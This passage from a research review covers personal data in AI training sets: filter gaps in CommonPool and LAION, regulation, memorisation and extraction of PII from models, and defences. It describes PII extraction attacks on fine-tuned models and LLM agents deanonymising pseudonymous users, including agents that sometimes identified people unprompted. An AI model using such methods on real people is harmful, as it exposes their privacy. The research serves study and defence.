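CommonPool's curators detected faces but did not search for other personal data, such as names, numbers or documents. Most of what the audit found had therefore never been through a privacy filter.

| What stayed in | Why |
|---|---|
| Small or dark faces | The face detector missed them |
| Names in captions, even beside a blurred face | The curators ran no filter for personal data on the captions |
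| Résumés, passports and payment cards | The curators did not search the writing inside images |
| Coordinates and names in Exif tags | The download tool copies the tags and does not clean them |
| Religion or sexual orientation beside a name | A PII filter could have removed the name, but the curators used none |

A better face detector would have helped somewhat. The curators measured a recall of 90.5% for SCRFD and 93.8% for Rekognition. Hong and colleagues think the curators may have chosen SCRFD because it is free and fast. Even Rekognition misses about one face in 16 by that measure, so switching would still have left many millions of faces unblurred.

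Removing the Exif tags would have been far easier, because a program can delete them without detecting anything. Most users of an image dataset would lose little.

Finding names inside images is much harder. Lohanimit, Wu and colleagues (2026) discovered this in *Privacy in Image Datasets* when they searched LAION-400M, an older set of 400 million captioned images, for pregnancy ultrasounds. They trained a classifier and, after removing duplicates and checking by hand, were left with 833 images. Many were baby shower invitations, which often give a name, address, date and phone number, or photos of couples holding the scan.

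The researchers enlarged the small images, rotated the tilted ones, read the text with a recognition program and had a vision-language model correct it. Presidio then searched the corrected text and reported personal details in 191 of the 833 images. Two of the researchers also read 200 of the images, which gave the following scores.

| Item | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.62 | 0.35 |
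| Location | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Date or time | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Phone number | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Presidio found only about a third of the names. It reported 228 different names in the 833 images. If 62% of those were correct and they made up 35% of all the names, the real number would be about 400 (228 × 0.62 ÷ 0.35). Typed résumés are probably easier to read than decorated invitations, so the same method might have done better on CommonPool's documents, but it would still have left many names in place.

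### Old datasets with the same problem

A dataset can be in use for years before anyone checks it. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) found sensitive personal data, including 2,342 US Social Security numbers, in 15,956 (4%) of the dataset's 400,000 scanned pages. The pages come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies rather than a web crawl, but since 2015 the dataset has been the standard test for programs that sort documents by type.

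Researchers replaced the personal details with invented ones and published the cleaned pages. To test whether this harmed the dataset, they ran a document classifier on 445 résumés before and after the change, and it classified every one the same way. The same cleaning could have been done in 2015 with little harm to research. Cleaning the dataset in 2026 does not remove personal data from the copies that laboratories already have, or from other datasets that draw on the same lawsuits and contain the same kinds of details.

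### What happens after release

Corrections made after a dataset's release reach only people who download it again. The curators of LAION-5B, a set of five billion captioned images that overlaps with CommonPool, withdrew it in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it. In August 2024, they published a version without the links to that material. By then, the developers of Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had trained image generators on parts of the original.

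CommonPool and the LAION datasets are lists of links, so a photo that filtering missed can still become unavailable. If someone deletes it from their blog, people who use the dataset later will not get it. A text dataset contains the text itself, so deleting the original page does not remove the text from the dataset.

Deleting an image from its website gives only partial protection. The dataset still lists the image's caption and address and the position of any face. People who already downloaded the image keep their copies, and the same picture may be on another site. Hong and colleagues traced one Social Security number to a social media account with the holder's name, but the copy in CommonPool came from a different image host, so deleting the original post would not have affected it.

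Links can also remain in a dataset after a site restricts access to its images. Of the 2.7 million links that failed in the audit, 19% failed because the server refused access. One site that now shows a login page supplied about 0.4% of CommonPool, or roughly 50 million images. Nobody can tell from the dataset whether the login page already existed when the curators collected the links.

The download tool ignores robots.txt, the file that lists which pages a website wants crawlers to avoid. It obeys only tags that a site attaches to individual images. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examines the 50 sites that supply the most images to an English part of CommonPool. Sites whose terms forbid scraping supplied about 60% of the images from this group.

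### Removal requests and opt-outs

When CommonPool's curators released the dataset, they wrote in its documentation that it was "highly likely" to contain sensitive data and recommended it for academic research only. But the licence on the list of links allows commercial use, so the recommendation is not binding.

Hugging Face, which hosts CommonPool, offers a connection to a Spawning AI tool that lets people search datasets for their own material and request its removal. The tool helps only people who know they may be in the dataset, and even they will find the search difficult. Lee and colleagues explain that CommonPool records the address of the image file, not of the page that showed it. The file is often on a storage service used by thousands of sites. If a local newspaper publishes a photo of Tomas Reuter, he cannot find it in CommonPool by searching for the newspaper's page.

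LAION once pointed people to a tool that searched its images by description. It could help people find pictures of themselves, but strangers could use it just as well to find those pictures. When one person found their own medical photos in LAION-5B, a member of the project replied that the website hosting the photos was responsible, since LAION stored only links. LAION later published a notice with an e-mail address for removal requests.

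Text datasets have similar arrangements. *EngGPT2* (2026), a paper on an Italian-led family of language models, notes that names and phone numbers may remain in FineWeb-2, one of its data sources. FineWeb-2 covers more than 1,000 languages and has the same narrow filter as FineWeb. Its builders provide a form for removal requests, but someone with a common name would first have to search five billion documents.

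Hugging Face's *Experimenting with Automatic PII Detection on the Hub using Presidio* describes a trial in which the company shows users a report of the personal data that Presidio detects in a dataset. This leaves the work of dealing with that data to the people who choose and publish datasets, who are better placed to do it than the people whose data is in them. But the report doesn't remove any personal data, and it reproduces Presidio's errors.

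Stricter filtering is easier for small collections. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where people compare chatbots and the operators publish the conversations. A language model checks each conversation for personal data, and the operators remove the whole conversation if the model finds any. This removes about 5% of conversations. The operators keep the unfiltered data under restricted access for researchers and offer a public form for reporting personal data the model missed. Builders of web-scale datasets could also offer a reporting form and restrict access to unfiltered data.

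Even after a successful removal request, everyone who copied the data still has to be told. Berkouk and Charles (2025), in *Open source AI project*, describe work at CNIL, the French data protection authority, on tracing which models and datasets on Hugging Face were derived from others. Without such records, a person would have to find and write to each user of the data separately.

### How regulators treat an imperfect filter

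European regulators treat filtering as a safeguard that counts in a developer's favour, but not as an exemption from the GDPR. Data is anonymous under the GDPR only if nobody can identify the person by any means reasonably likely to be used. Hong and colleagues conclude that CommonPool fails this test, because blurring a face does little to hide someone's identity when the caption names them. No court or regulator has adopted their legal analysis for CommonPool.

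Developers who scrape the web without consent usually rely on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that requires them to weigh their own interests against those of the people concerned. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, set up a taskforce on ChatGPT. In May 2024 the taskforce wrote that safeguards, such as deleting or anonymising scraped personal data before training, can tip this balance towards the developer. It accepted that nobody can examine every item in a scraped dataset, but called for filtering sensitive data both during collection and immediately afterwards. It also said OpenAI must prove that its measures work, which would be hard for a developer that has never measured its filter's recall.

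In a December 2024 opinion, the Board suggested further measures, such as leaving out websites that object to scraping and waiting a reasonable time between collecting data and training on it. The wait gives people a chance to object, but only if they know about the collection.

In its June 2025 guidance on web scraping, CNIL says developers should decide in advance what data they need, exclude the rest, and delete any irrelevant data they collect anyway. If a developer takes these precautions and some sensitive data still remains, its presence is not unlawful in itself, but the developer has to delete it once they learn it is there.

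Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission made similar demands earlier, in a warning about generative AI on 2 June 2023 that addressed OpenAI specifically. According to Minamoto and colleagues, the commission stressed that developers must keep sensitive information out of training datasets and delete or suitably process any that gets in. It asked OpenAI to reduce such information as far as possible after collection, so it evidently did not expect a perfect filter.

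In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a rule of this kind to the GDPR. AI developers could lawfully hold leftover sensitive data if they had taken suitable measures to avoid collecting it. They would have to remove any they found or, if that took disproportionate effort, make sure it did not appear in a model's output or reach anyone else. A company that keeps its dataset private might manage this second option, but a builder who publishes a dataset could not, because publishing it passes the data on. The proposal was not yet law in October 2026.

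Anyone who holds the data therefore still has several duties after filtering. In Hong and colleagues' reading of the GDPR, a company that trains on CommonPool must have a legal ground, give notice and assess the risks. It must also answer people who ask to see or delete their data, which means finding one person among billions of images. If the company's copy leaked, it might have to notify people it has no way to contact.

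Oregon's privacy law, like California's, exempts publicly available information, but it requires consent for sensitive data and treats all data about a child under 13 as sensitive. Hong and colleagues think Oregon's regulator could apply this rule to the children's photos in CommonPool. Regulators can also argue that a partial filter proves its builder knew of the risk, as Hong and colleagues suggest about the face blurring.

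Regulators run into the same limits when they specify a filter themselves. The European Commission drew up measures for anonymising the search data that EU law obliges Google to share with rival search engines. These combine a name detector with a threshold that lets common words and names through. *Anonymous in Name Only* (2026) tested the measures on search queries from Ireland and Spain by looking for phrases such as "my name". Hundreds of Irish queries and several thousand Spanish ones still contained a full name, and many of the Spanish queries had a first name and two surnames. The threshold had let them through because each word in the name was common enough by itself, even though the full name was not.

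## What a trained model can repeat

A chatbot can expose personal data to many more people than would open its training dataset. If a filter misses someone's phone number, the model may learn it and give it to a stranger. Researchers test for this by trying to extract personal data from trained models.

### Memorisation and extraction

A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose an advertisement reads "Pram for sale, hardly used. Ring Tomas on 020 7946 0123", and the phone number makes up eight tokens. A model that gives each of them a probability of 0.9 will write the whole number after "Ring Tomas on" in 0.9⁸, or 43%, of attempts. A model that was not trained on the advertisement might produce the London code, but its chance of producing the other eight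 digits is about one in 100 million.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, distinguish memorisation from extraction. A model has memorised a passage if it gives that passage a higher probability than it gives to similar text outside its training data. Extraction means getting the model to write a memorised passage in response to a prompt. Some memorised passages are impossible to extract in practice. Cooper and colleagues tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B on books and found that a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ for a 50-token passage could be evidence of memorisation, although nobody could run the model often enough to see such a passage appear.

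To test whether a model can repeat an item from its training data, a tester usually gives the model the words just before the item and checks whether it continues with exactly that item. In these tests, the model normally picks the most probable token at each step, a method called greedy decoding, so it gives the same answer every time. The tester needs the training data, so most of these tests use open models.

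Someone who has the text that comes before a piece of personal data usually has the whole page, including the data. The completion test therefore shows what a model has stored, which is usually more than someone without the page would get out of it.

### 483 items from the Pile

In their 2026 study, Subramani and colleagues ran this test on Pythia, a 2023 family of open models trained on the Pile. They used the 483 e-mail addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses that they had confirmed by hand among their detectors' matches. Each prompt contained up to 80 tokens of the text preceding the item. The largest model they tested, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia-6.9b, completed 66 of the 483 items exactly, or 13.6%.

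The table gives the percentage of items that each model completed exactly. The number of items of each type follows from the published percentages.

| Parameters | E-mail (214) | IP address (127) | Phone (61) | Phone with +1 (81) | All types, items completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 2.3 | 4.7 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13 |
| 410 million | 8.4 | 7.1 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 32 |
| 1 billion | 12.6 | 7.9 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 40 |
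| 1.4 billion | 16.4 | 11.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 53 |
| 2.8 billion | 19.6 | 14.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 62 |
| 6.9 billion | 19.6 | 14.2 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 66 |

Larger models completed more e-mail and IP addresses, though the two largest tied. Phone numbers showed no clear trend, but the samples were too small to reveal one. Pythia-6.9b's 3.3%, for example, is two numbers out of 61.

Subramani and colleagues also scored partial matches. They divided the number of single-character edits needed to correct the model's answer by the length of the real item, then subtracted the result from 1. If the model wrote 020 7946 0588 for Tomas's number, it would need three edits in 13 characters and score 0.77, although the number would not reach him. Longer prompts gave higher scores, but even with only the ten tokens before an item, Pythia-6.9b averaged 0.34. Part of that average probably comes from predictable pieces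 such as ".com". The model also completed area codes five times as often as full phone numbers, and an area code is easy to guess when the page names a town.

### Memory or guesswork

Many e-mail addresses follow a pattern, so a model given the prompt "Write to Ilse Varga at Gmail:" might produce ilse.varga@gmail.com even if that address was not in its training data. If the address is in the training data, the completion test counts even a guess as a success.

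Cooper and colleagues therefore compare each result with text that the model cannot have memorised. In an extreme example, they told OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data is public, to repeat passages they gave it. It repeated passages from its training data and from elsewhere equally often, so the copying was not evidence of memorisation. In a more realistic test with Wikipedia articles, the model correctly completed 7.54% of ten-token endings from its training data, but also 1.84% of comparable unseen endings. Guessing could therefore explain about 24% of the apparent extractions. For 50-token endings, the figures were 0.74% and 0.02%, as quoted in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026). Long matches are therefore much stronger evidence of memorisation than short ones, such as e-mail addresses and phone numbers.

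The comparison can also test a single item. Suppose a tester writes 999 similar advertisements with invented phone numbers and measures the probability that the model gives to each number. Cooper and colleagues calculate

p = (1 + number of invented items that score at least as high as the real one) ÷ (number of invented items + 1)

If no invented number scores as high as Tomas's, p is 1/1,000, and guessing is an unlikely explanation. The test works only if the invented advertisements closely resemble the real one. The tester also has to allow for the number of tests, because a threshold of 1/1,000 would falsely flag about 1,000 of a million phone numbers that were not in the training data.

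*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, which covers 32 languages, attributes most of the leaks it found to guessing from the prompt. It tested three multilingual models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, by giving them the 100 tokens before each item. The largest model completed 1.08% of e-mail addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers, far less than Pythia did. The paper then measured the longest run of characters that each item had in common with its prompt, as a fraction of the item's length. This overlap averaged 0.90 for the e-mail addresses that the model completed and 0.50 for the others. The model completed almost no addresses with an overlap below 0.5. Many of the phone numbers it got right followed a nearly identical fax number or extension.

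When given only a person's name, the models produced the correct e-mail address in about 0.06% of attempts, and roughly 80% of those addresses were at Gmail. The models also completed addresses that were not in their training data when the prompt contained enough clues, and no filter could prevent these guesses.

The overlap measure can also miss real memorisation, because it would exclude ilse.varga@gmail.com even if a model had memorised the address as well as being able to guess it. The measure also doesn't explain why Pythia completed almost 20 times as many e-mail addresses. The two studies used different models and drew their test items from different text, and the sample from the Pile may have included more addresses that appear many times. Without a set of similar addresses that Pythia never saw, nobody can tell how many of its 42 correct e-mail addresses were guesses.

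### Newer models and ordinary prompts

People don't usually prompt a chatbot with half a web page, so developers can reply that this matters little. Barmina and colleagues tested more ordinary prompts on three open models, the largest of which was OLMo 3 32B, trained on Dolma 3. They searched the full training data for passages matching each output and counted the outputs with a match of at least 50 tokens. The ranges in the table cover four pairings of model and training dataset.

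| Prompt | Outputs with a long match |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| Unseen sentence similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| First 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| None | 1.9–41.4% |

The models rarely reproduced long passages when prompted with ordinary sentences. Without a prompt, OLMo 3 had the highest rate, 41.4%, but most of what it reproduced was harmless. Barmina and colleagues inspected 100 of these matches, and 72 were coding exercises or code. The other models mostly reproduced licences, templates and old newspaper notices. Repetition in the training data explains many of these matches, but not all. Without a prompt, 6.6% of the outputs of Comma, a seven-billion-parameter model, contained a long passage that occurred only once in its training data.

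This study did not look for personal data, and a 50-token threshold would miss a leaked phone number in an otherwise new sentence. The 32-language study comes closer, because its researchers asked the models for lists of personal e-mail addresses and phone numbers, without naming anyone. In the largest model's output, 0.29% of the e-mail addresses (140) and 0.28% of the phone numbers (2,074) were in its training data. Some of the matches were general addresses beginning with "info" or "service". A stranger reading the lists could not have told which entries came from the training data.

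The evidence suggests that, in ordinary use, models rarely reveal contact details scraped from the web. But if a model could complete only one in 1,000 of the Pile's estimated 12.6 million e-mail addresses, that would still be 12,600 addresses. The tests above also used models without the further training that turns a text generator into a chatbot. Barmina and colleagues warn that this training could increase or reduce how much a model reproduces. This training doesn't remove what the model has memorised, since earlier researchers partly reversed a commercial model's alignment training and recovered training data from it.

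The claim is much weaker for models that a company has fine-tuned on its own customers' conversations. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* describes an attack on Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on medical conversations with invented personal details. The attacker knows a patient's name, can see the probabilities of the next tokens, and lists the model's 50 most likely e-mail addresses for that person. The list included the correct address in 15.9% of attempts. The same attack on the original model, which had never seen these invented patients, succeeded by guessing in 7.9% of attempts, so fine-tuning roughly doubled the rate.

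They repeated the attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed Google model that customers can fine-tune through an online service, and the rate rose from 5.5% to 13.2%. A successful attacker would still have to find out which of the 50 addresses was the right one. Dates of birth were much safer. Given only the name, Qwen listed the right date in about 0.2% of attempts.

### How one person's data affects another's

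A model may output an e-mail address that its previous version did not. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, mainly with GPT-2-XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text with real e-mail addresses inserted from the Enron collection, a public archive of company e-mails. Each address appeared only once, and they checked that the original model didn't already produce any of them.

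Researchers tested a model for leaks by giving it 25,000 prompts, each made of ten tokens from random web pages, and searching the answers for addresses from the training data. An attacker using this method does not need to know the text that surrounded an address in that data.

Researchers saved a copy of the model after every tenth of the training and tested each copy. The model did not repeat some addresses just after training on them, but did after training on other text. These delayed cases made up as much as a third of the memorised addresses. Similar addresses in the later text seem to be the cause. The researchers took 177 of the delayed addresses, removed all text containing matching names from the later training data, and trained again. The model then repeated only ten of them. It may therefore repeat an address like john.mccarthy@gmail.com because it has since trained on other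 Johns' addresses. Tests with Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B showed similar trends.

Second, they fine-tuned ten models on growing sets of addresses, from 10% of the collection to all of it. When each token was sampled from the 40 most likely, the model trained on half the addresses leaked 57 of them, and the model trained on all of them leaked 283, about five times as many. Adding the other 90% of the collection also raised the number of leaks from the first 10% by up to 7.5 times.

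Third, they tested what happens when a developer removes addresses that have leaked:

1. They gave the model the 25,000 prompts, with greedy decoding, and listed every training address that came out.
2. They deleted the listed addresses from the data and fine-tuned the original GPT-2-XL again on the rest.
3. They gave the new model the same prompts and listed any new addresses.
4. They repeated the removal and fine-tuning until no more addresses came out.

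The first removal worked for the addresses on the list, but the new model revealed others that the first model had not. The prompts stopped producing addresses only after four rounds of removal, and other prompts might still have found some. Deleting a random tenth of all the addresses also exposed new ones.

Any retraining can change a model's output slightly, so the researchers trained five more models on the full data for comparison. In all five trials, the models trained after a removal revealed more distinct addresses than the comparison models did. The first model had already given the newly exposed addresses a fairly high probability, just short of what was needed to reveal them, and removing the other addresses was enough to expose them.

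The experiments used small models and fine-tuning data, and they covered only e-mail addresses. Enron addresses often follow a pattern, so some of the leaks may have been guesses. A model that has seen more of these addresses could also guess better.

In the second and third experiments, both adding and removing addresses led to new leaks. The effect of removal probably depends on how many addresses are removed. A filter that removes most of the addresses in a dataset should also make the model less likely to repeat the ones it misses, since they are in the same position as the first 10% before the rest were added. A filter that removes only a few may shift the risk to other people. Better recall could therefore also protect people whose details the filter misses.

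The third experiment is more troubling for deletion requests. Suppose Tomas asks a company to remove his e-mail address, and the company deletes it and retrains its model. Tomas's address is gone, but the new model may reveal Ilse's, and she has made no request and has no reason to check. The company would have to test the new model for everyone's data, not only his. Even if the test found nothing, later fine-tuning could make the model reveal addresses from earlier training.

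### Other defences

Filtering is one of several ways to keep personal data out of a model's answers. Developers can also remove duplicates, limit how much the model learns from each record, make a trained model forget the data, or check its output.

**Removing duplicates** helps because models memorise repeated text more readily. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested this by inserting invented biographies into the training data of models with one and eight billion parameters. They randomly assigned each biography to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. When a biography appeared 16 times in 100 billion tokens, the larger model could almost always supply a missing detail if given the rest of the biography, but did much worse if given only the name. The same number of copies had less effect in a dataset of 500 billion tokens.

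Deduplication programs delete copies of a page, but they leave personal details that appear on many different pages. A council clerk's e-mail address may be at the foot of hundreds of notices, each with its own text. Rewording doesn't prevent memorisation either. When biographies were repeated many times, the larger model recalled details from a name alone more accurately if it had trained on paraphrases than on exact copies. Deduplication also misses some copies. Dolma 3's builders removed most duplicates, yet the long passages that OLMo 3 reproduced typically began with text that occurred between 18 and 71 times in its training data.

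Wei and colleagues also suggest putting sensitive data early in training. Their models had forgotten biographies that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but reproduced those in the last quarter more often than usual. This is a risky defence on its own, because Borkar and colleagues found that similar text later in training can bring a forgotten address back.

**Differential privacy** is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result of training. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. For every possible set of outcomes, the training method must satisfy

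P(outcome with D) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome with D′) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. To train a model this way, a developer caps how far each example can change the model and adds random noise to the changes. With ε = 1, a leak that had a one-in-a-million chance without Tomas's record could rise to about 2.7 in a million with it. With ε = 8, the limit is about one in 335, so the formal guarantee is weak.

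The guarantee also applies to each record separately. If Tomas's number is in five records, the factor e^ε becomes e^(5ε), which for ε = 8 is too large to be a useful guarantee. Lukas and colleagues explain that differential privacy protects the person who contributed a record better than the people described in it.

A 2023 study compared differentially private training with scrubbing, its term for removing the names and other personal items found by two named-entity recognition (NER) tools. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, on European human rights judgments, using ε = 8 for the private training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better.

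| Measure | No defence | Differential privacy | Scrubbing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of personal items in the training data that came out | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Share of the personal items in the output that were in the training data | 30% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Missing name recovered from the surrounding text | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Missing item picked from 100 candidates | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
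| Perplexity | 9 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

Models trained with differential privacy leaked far less personal data than its formal limit suggests, and they never leaked items that appeared only once in the training data. Scrubbing seems to have done better still, but its measurements of zero leakage are partly due to the researchers using NER tools both to remove personal items and to identify them for the test. A name that the tools missed would not have counted as a leak. The researchers cite recall of 97% for names and 80% for care unit numbers on clinical notes.

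Scrubbing and differential privacy both made the model's predictions worse. With scrubbing, the decline may come mostly from the missing names themselves, because masking the personal items in the undefended model's output also raised its perplexity from 9 to 14. Lukas and colleagues applied differential privacy only while fine-tuning, so their results don't show how it would affect a model trained with it on web text from the start.

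In the 2026 study of fine-tuned models, researchers ran Presidio on medical and legal conversations into which they had inserted known personal details. Presidio left nearly half of the location mentions unmasked. It sometimes missed street addresses and postcodes or labelled them as people's names, and it masked medication quantities as dates of birth. Presidio handled e-mail addresses better. Models trained on the scrubbed text left placeholders in 35.7% of their answers to medical tasks that needed personal details, and in 15.2% of their answers to such legal tasks.

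**Unlearning** is meant to remove the effect of particular records from a trained model. The most reliable way is to delete the records and train again, as Borkar and colleagues did, but doing this for a large model after every request would be very expensive. Faster methods adjust the finished model. Borkar and colleagues did not test these methods, so it is unclear whether they also expose other people's data. Their paper cites work in which unlearning made it easier to tell whether other records had been in the training data.

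Further training on new text is a poor substitute for removing the data. Danish researchers continued training Comma on a mixture that was two-thirds Danish text and one-third text from its original training data. When prompted with text from the original data, the model repeated a long passage from it in 11.4% of answers, down from 13.6%.

**Output filters** check a model's answer for personal data before the user sees it. A developer can add one without retraining the model and improve it at any time. But these filters face the same problems as dataset filters, such as telling a plumber's business number from his private one. They also have to let some private details through. If Tomas asks a chatbot to tidy up his pram advertisement, the answer should contain his phone number.

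A model with an output filter still contains what it has memorised, and the filter works only where the developer controls the output. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the filter.

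## Identifying people without names or numbers

Suppose a crawl picks up this invented forum post, and a filter has already removed the username:

"Ten weeks sober. I teach chemistry in Dunmere, so I can't exactly tell people here. Still swam the harbour race on Saturday."

The post has no name, number or address. The filters on published web corpora detect items such as e-mail addresses and phone numbers, so they would leave it unchanged. But it contains three indirect identifiers, and each one shrinks the group of people who could have written it. The numbers in this example are made up.

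| What a reader knows about the writer | People who fit |
|---|---|
| An adult in this country | 20,000,000 |
| Lives in Dunmere | 9,000 |
| Teaches chemistry there | 4 |
| Swam the harbour race | 1 |

The school publishes its staff list and the swimming club publishes its results, and only one name appears in both. Anyone who reads those two pages and the post can link that name to the drinking problem.

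Masking the town may not hide the writer. Suppose 2% of adults in each harbour town swim in its race, and six towns with 24 chemistry teachers between them held a race that Saturday. The chance that none of the other 23 teachers swam is 0.98²³, or 63%, so the writer would probably still be the only match. A filter would also have to remove the job or the race, which would leave little of the post.

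### Private information has no fixed form

Pattern rules and name detectors work on items with clear boundaries in the text. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, argue that most private information has no such boundaries. In their example, Alice texts Bob about her divorce. Bob asks about custody of the children and later messages Charlie about the divorce. Deleting Alice's messages leaves Bob's question, which reveals the divorce without mentioning it. Deleting the whole conversation still leaves Bob's message to Charlie.

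Whether a text breaches someone's privacy also depends on who learns what, as in Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. Information can be private even when many people know it. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore companies, for over a year before publishing, and kept the material confidential throughout. Under a rule that treats widely repeated facts as harmless, it would have been released.

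Brown and colleagues conclude that filters work only for items that have a well-defined form and are private in any setting. They want developers to train on text that people meant for the general public, though they admit that such text is hard to separate from the rest. A current language model would probably recognize what Bob's custody question implies, so their doubts about whether software could understand hints are less convincing now. But even a perfect model couldn't work out from a message whom Alice had allowed Bob to tell.

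### Direct and indirect identifiers

The European Court of Human Rights judgments in which Presidio missed every case number come from *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2022). In each of its 1,268 judgments, law students marked the text that should be hidden to conceal one named person's identity. A direct identifier, such as a full name or case number, belongs to that person alone. Only details that a stranger might know or find out count as indirect identifiers. A home town counts, but the exact time of a trip to the grocery store usually doesn't.

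Of the 155,006 items the students marked as personal information, 4.4% were direct identifiers, 63.4% were indirect identifiers, and the rest could be left in. The students agreed on only two thirds of the items, partly because different choices can protect a person equally well. For example, if someone's town is removed, it may be safe to leave in their job.

The benchmark requires a filter to mask every mention of an item, and it scores direct and indirect identifiers separately. In a worked example, a British researcher called John Doe brings a numbered case against the Kingdom of Sweden on a certain date. Two annotators both mark the name and the case number as direct identifiers. The first marks "British" and the date as indirect identifiers, and the second marks Sweden, the date and "researcher". Presidio masks the name, the date and Sweden, so it covers 2 of the 4 direct marks, a recall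 of 0.5, and 3 of the 5 indirect marks, a recall of 0.6.

Pilán and colleagues also trained a model on the students' choices. On new judgments it hid every direct identifier and 92% of the indirect ones, with a precision of 0.84. However, court judgments resemble one another far more than web pages do, and the students needed an average of 22 minutes to label each judgment, including checks. At that speed, labeling a million web pages would take about 200 years of full-time work.

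### What models infer from ordinary posts

Language models can often infer personal details that a writer never stated. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested how well nine models could infer eight attributes, including age, income, location and place of birth, from 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments. The best result was about 85% accuracy with one guess and 95% with three. In one example, someone complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers make this manoeuvre.

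Staab and colleagues labelled the profiles themselves, so the scores measure agreement with careful human readers, not with verified facts. Labelling took about 112 hours, and they estimate that the models were 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper. Even after a commercial tool anonymised the comments, the models could still infer many attributes from slang and context.

Two years later, a system of GPT-4 agents inferred an average of 86 attributes per Reddit user (*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, 2025), compared with the three in the Dunmere post.

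### From a text to a name

An inferred attribute narrows the set of candidates, but someone still has to identify the person. Until recently that took a skilled investigator hours, and the effort protected most people who wrote under a pseudonym. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) call this protection "practical obscurity" and conclude in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that it no longer holds.

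The researchers needed to know the right answers, so they used people who weren't trying to hide their identities. Some had linked to their LinkedIn profile from their account on the technology forum Hacker News, and the researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. In other tests, they split one Reddit user's comments into two sets and treated them as two accounts. Recall and precision in the table describe matched people rather than flagged items.

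| Test | People to match | Candidates | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users, by agents with web search | 338 | Open web | 67% | 90% |
| LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | 987 | 89,000 | 45.1% | 99% |
| Reddit comments, split by date | 5,000 | 10,000 | About a third | 99% |
| Reddit film reviews, split by forum | 9,781 | 9,781 | 2.8% | 99% |

An older method that compares lists of attributes had a recall of 0.1% in the second test. The agents in the first test cost $1 to $4 per person.

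The film test was the hardest because the models were given only opinions about films. Even so, harmless posts became more identifying as they accumulated. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for users who had mentioned just one film in both sets and 48.1% for those with ten or more in common.

A larger pool of candidates gives people only limited extra protection. When the pool of Hacker News accounts grew from 1,000 to 89,000, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% to 55%. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate to about 45% for a million candidates, with wide margins of error. The people in these tests had once linked their accounts openly. Real pseudonymous users are probably harder to find, so recall for them is likely lower.

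The newest test uses 822 invented interviews about work, each based on public information about a real person who had answered questions on Reddit. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, removed the names and other direct identifiers and asked 15 language model versions to name the speaker. The five best named the right person in 47 to 48% of the interviews. Six of the versions also produced many wrong names, but when the researchers kept only answers a model had rated as highly confident, 89 to 97% were correct.

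Presidio offered little protection. Wen and Li ran it on 143 interviews in which at least one model had already identified the speaker. Average accuracy across 12 model versions fell from 75% to 62%, and at least one model still identified the speaker in 85% of the interviews. Presidio had changed only 0.42% of the characters, because a job description combined with a project and a time period contains few names to mask.

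Wrong answers also cause harm. When the right person appeared in a model's search results but the model chose someone else, it usually named a specific stranger, who would then be linked to an interview they never gave.

Models can also identify people when nobody asks them to. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that agents sometimes identified people during harmless analysis tasks, though they did so more often when asked.

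Chat logs are harder to link because the messages are short. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tried to match each user's latest conversations to earlier ones in two published collections of conversations with AI models. The publishers had already filtered out the PII they detected. With a threshold that wrongly accepted 10% of outsiders, the researchers matched at least one conversation for 50 to 75% of about 30 programmers, but for at most 10% of 500 to 1,500 general users.

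For general users, the method would produce mostly false matches. If 1,000 known users were mixed with 9,000 outsiders, it would correctly match about 100 people and wrongly accept 900.

### Rewriting the text

The same abilities can also help protect people's privacy. A language model can replace "I teach chemistry in Dunmere" with "I work in a school", which still makes sense but no longer identifies one person.

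*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao et al., 2026) compared such rewriting with ordinary filters on synthetic texts about people with realistic American demographics. A person counted as re-identified if a model recovered a direct identifier, or if the indirect details it recovered gave it more than a one-in-five chance of picking the right person from the US population. The table gives the percentage of people re-identified, and its last column covers texts that only imply the indirect details.

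| Method | Details in standard form | Details in unusual form | Details only implied |
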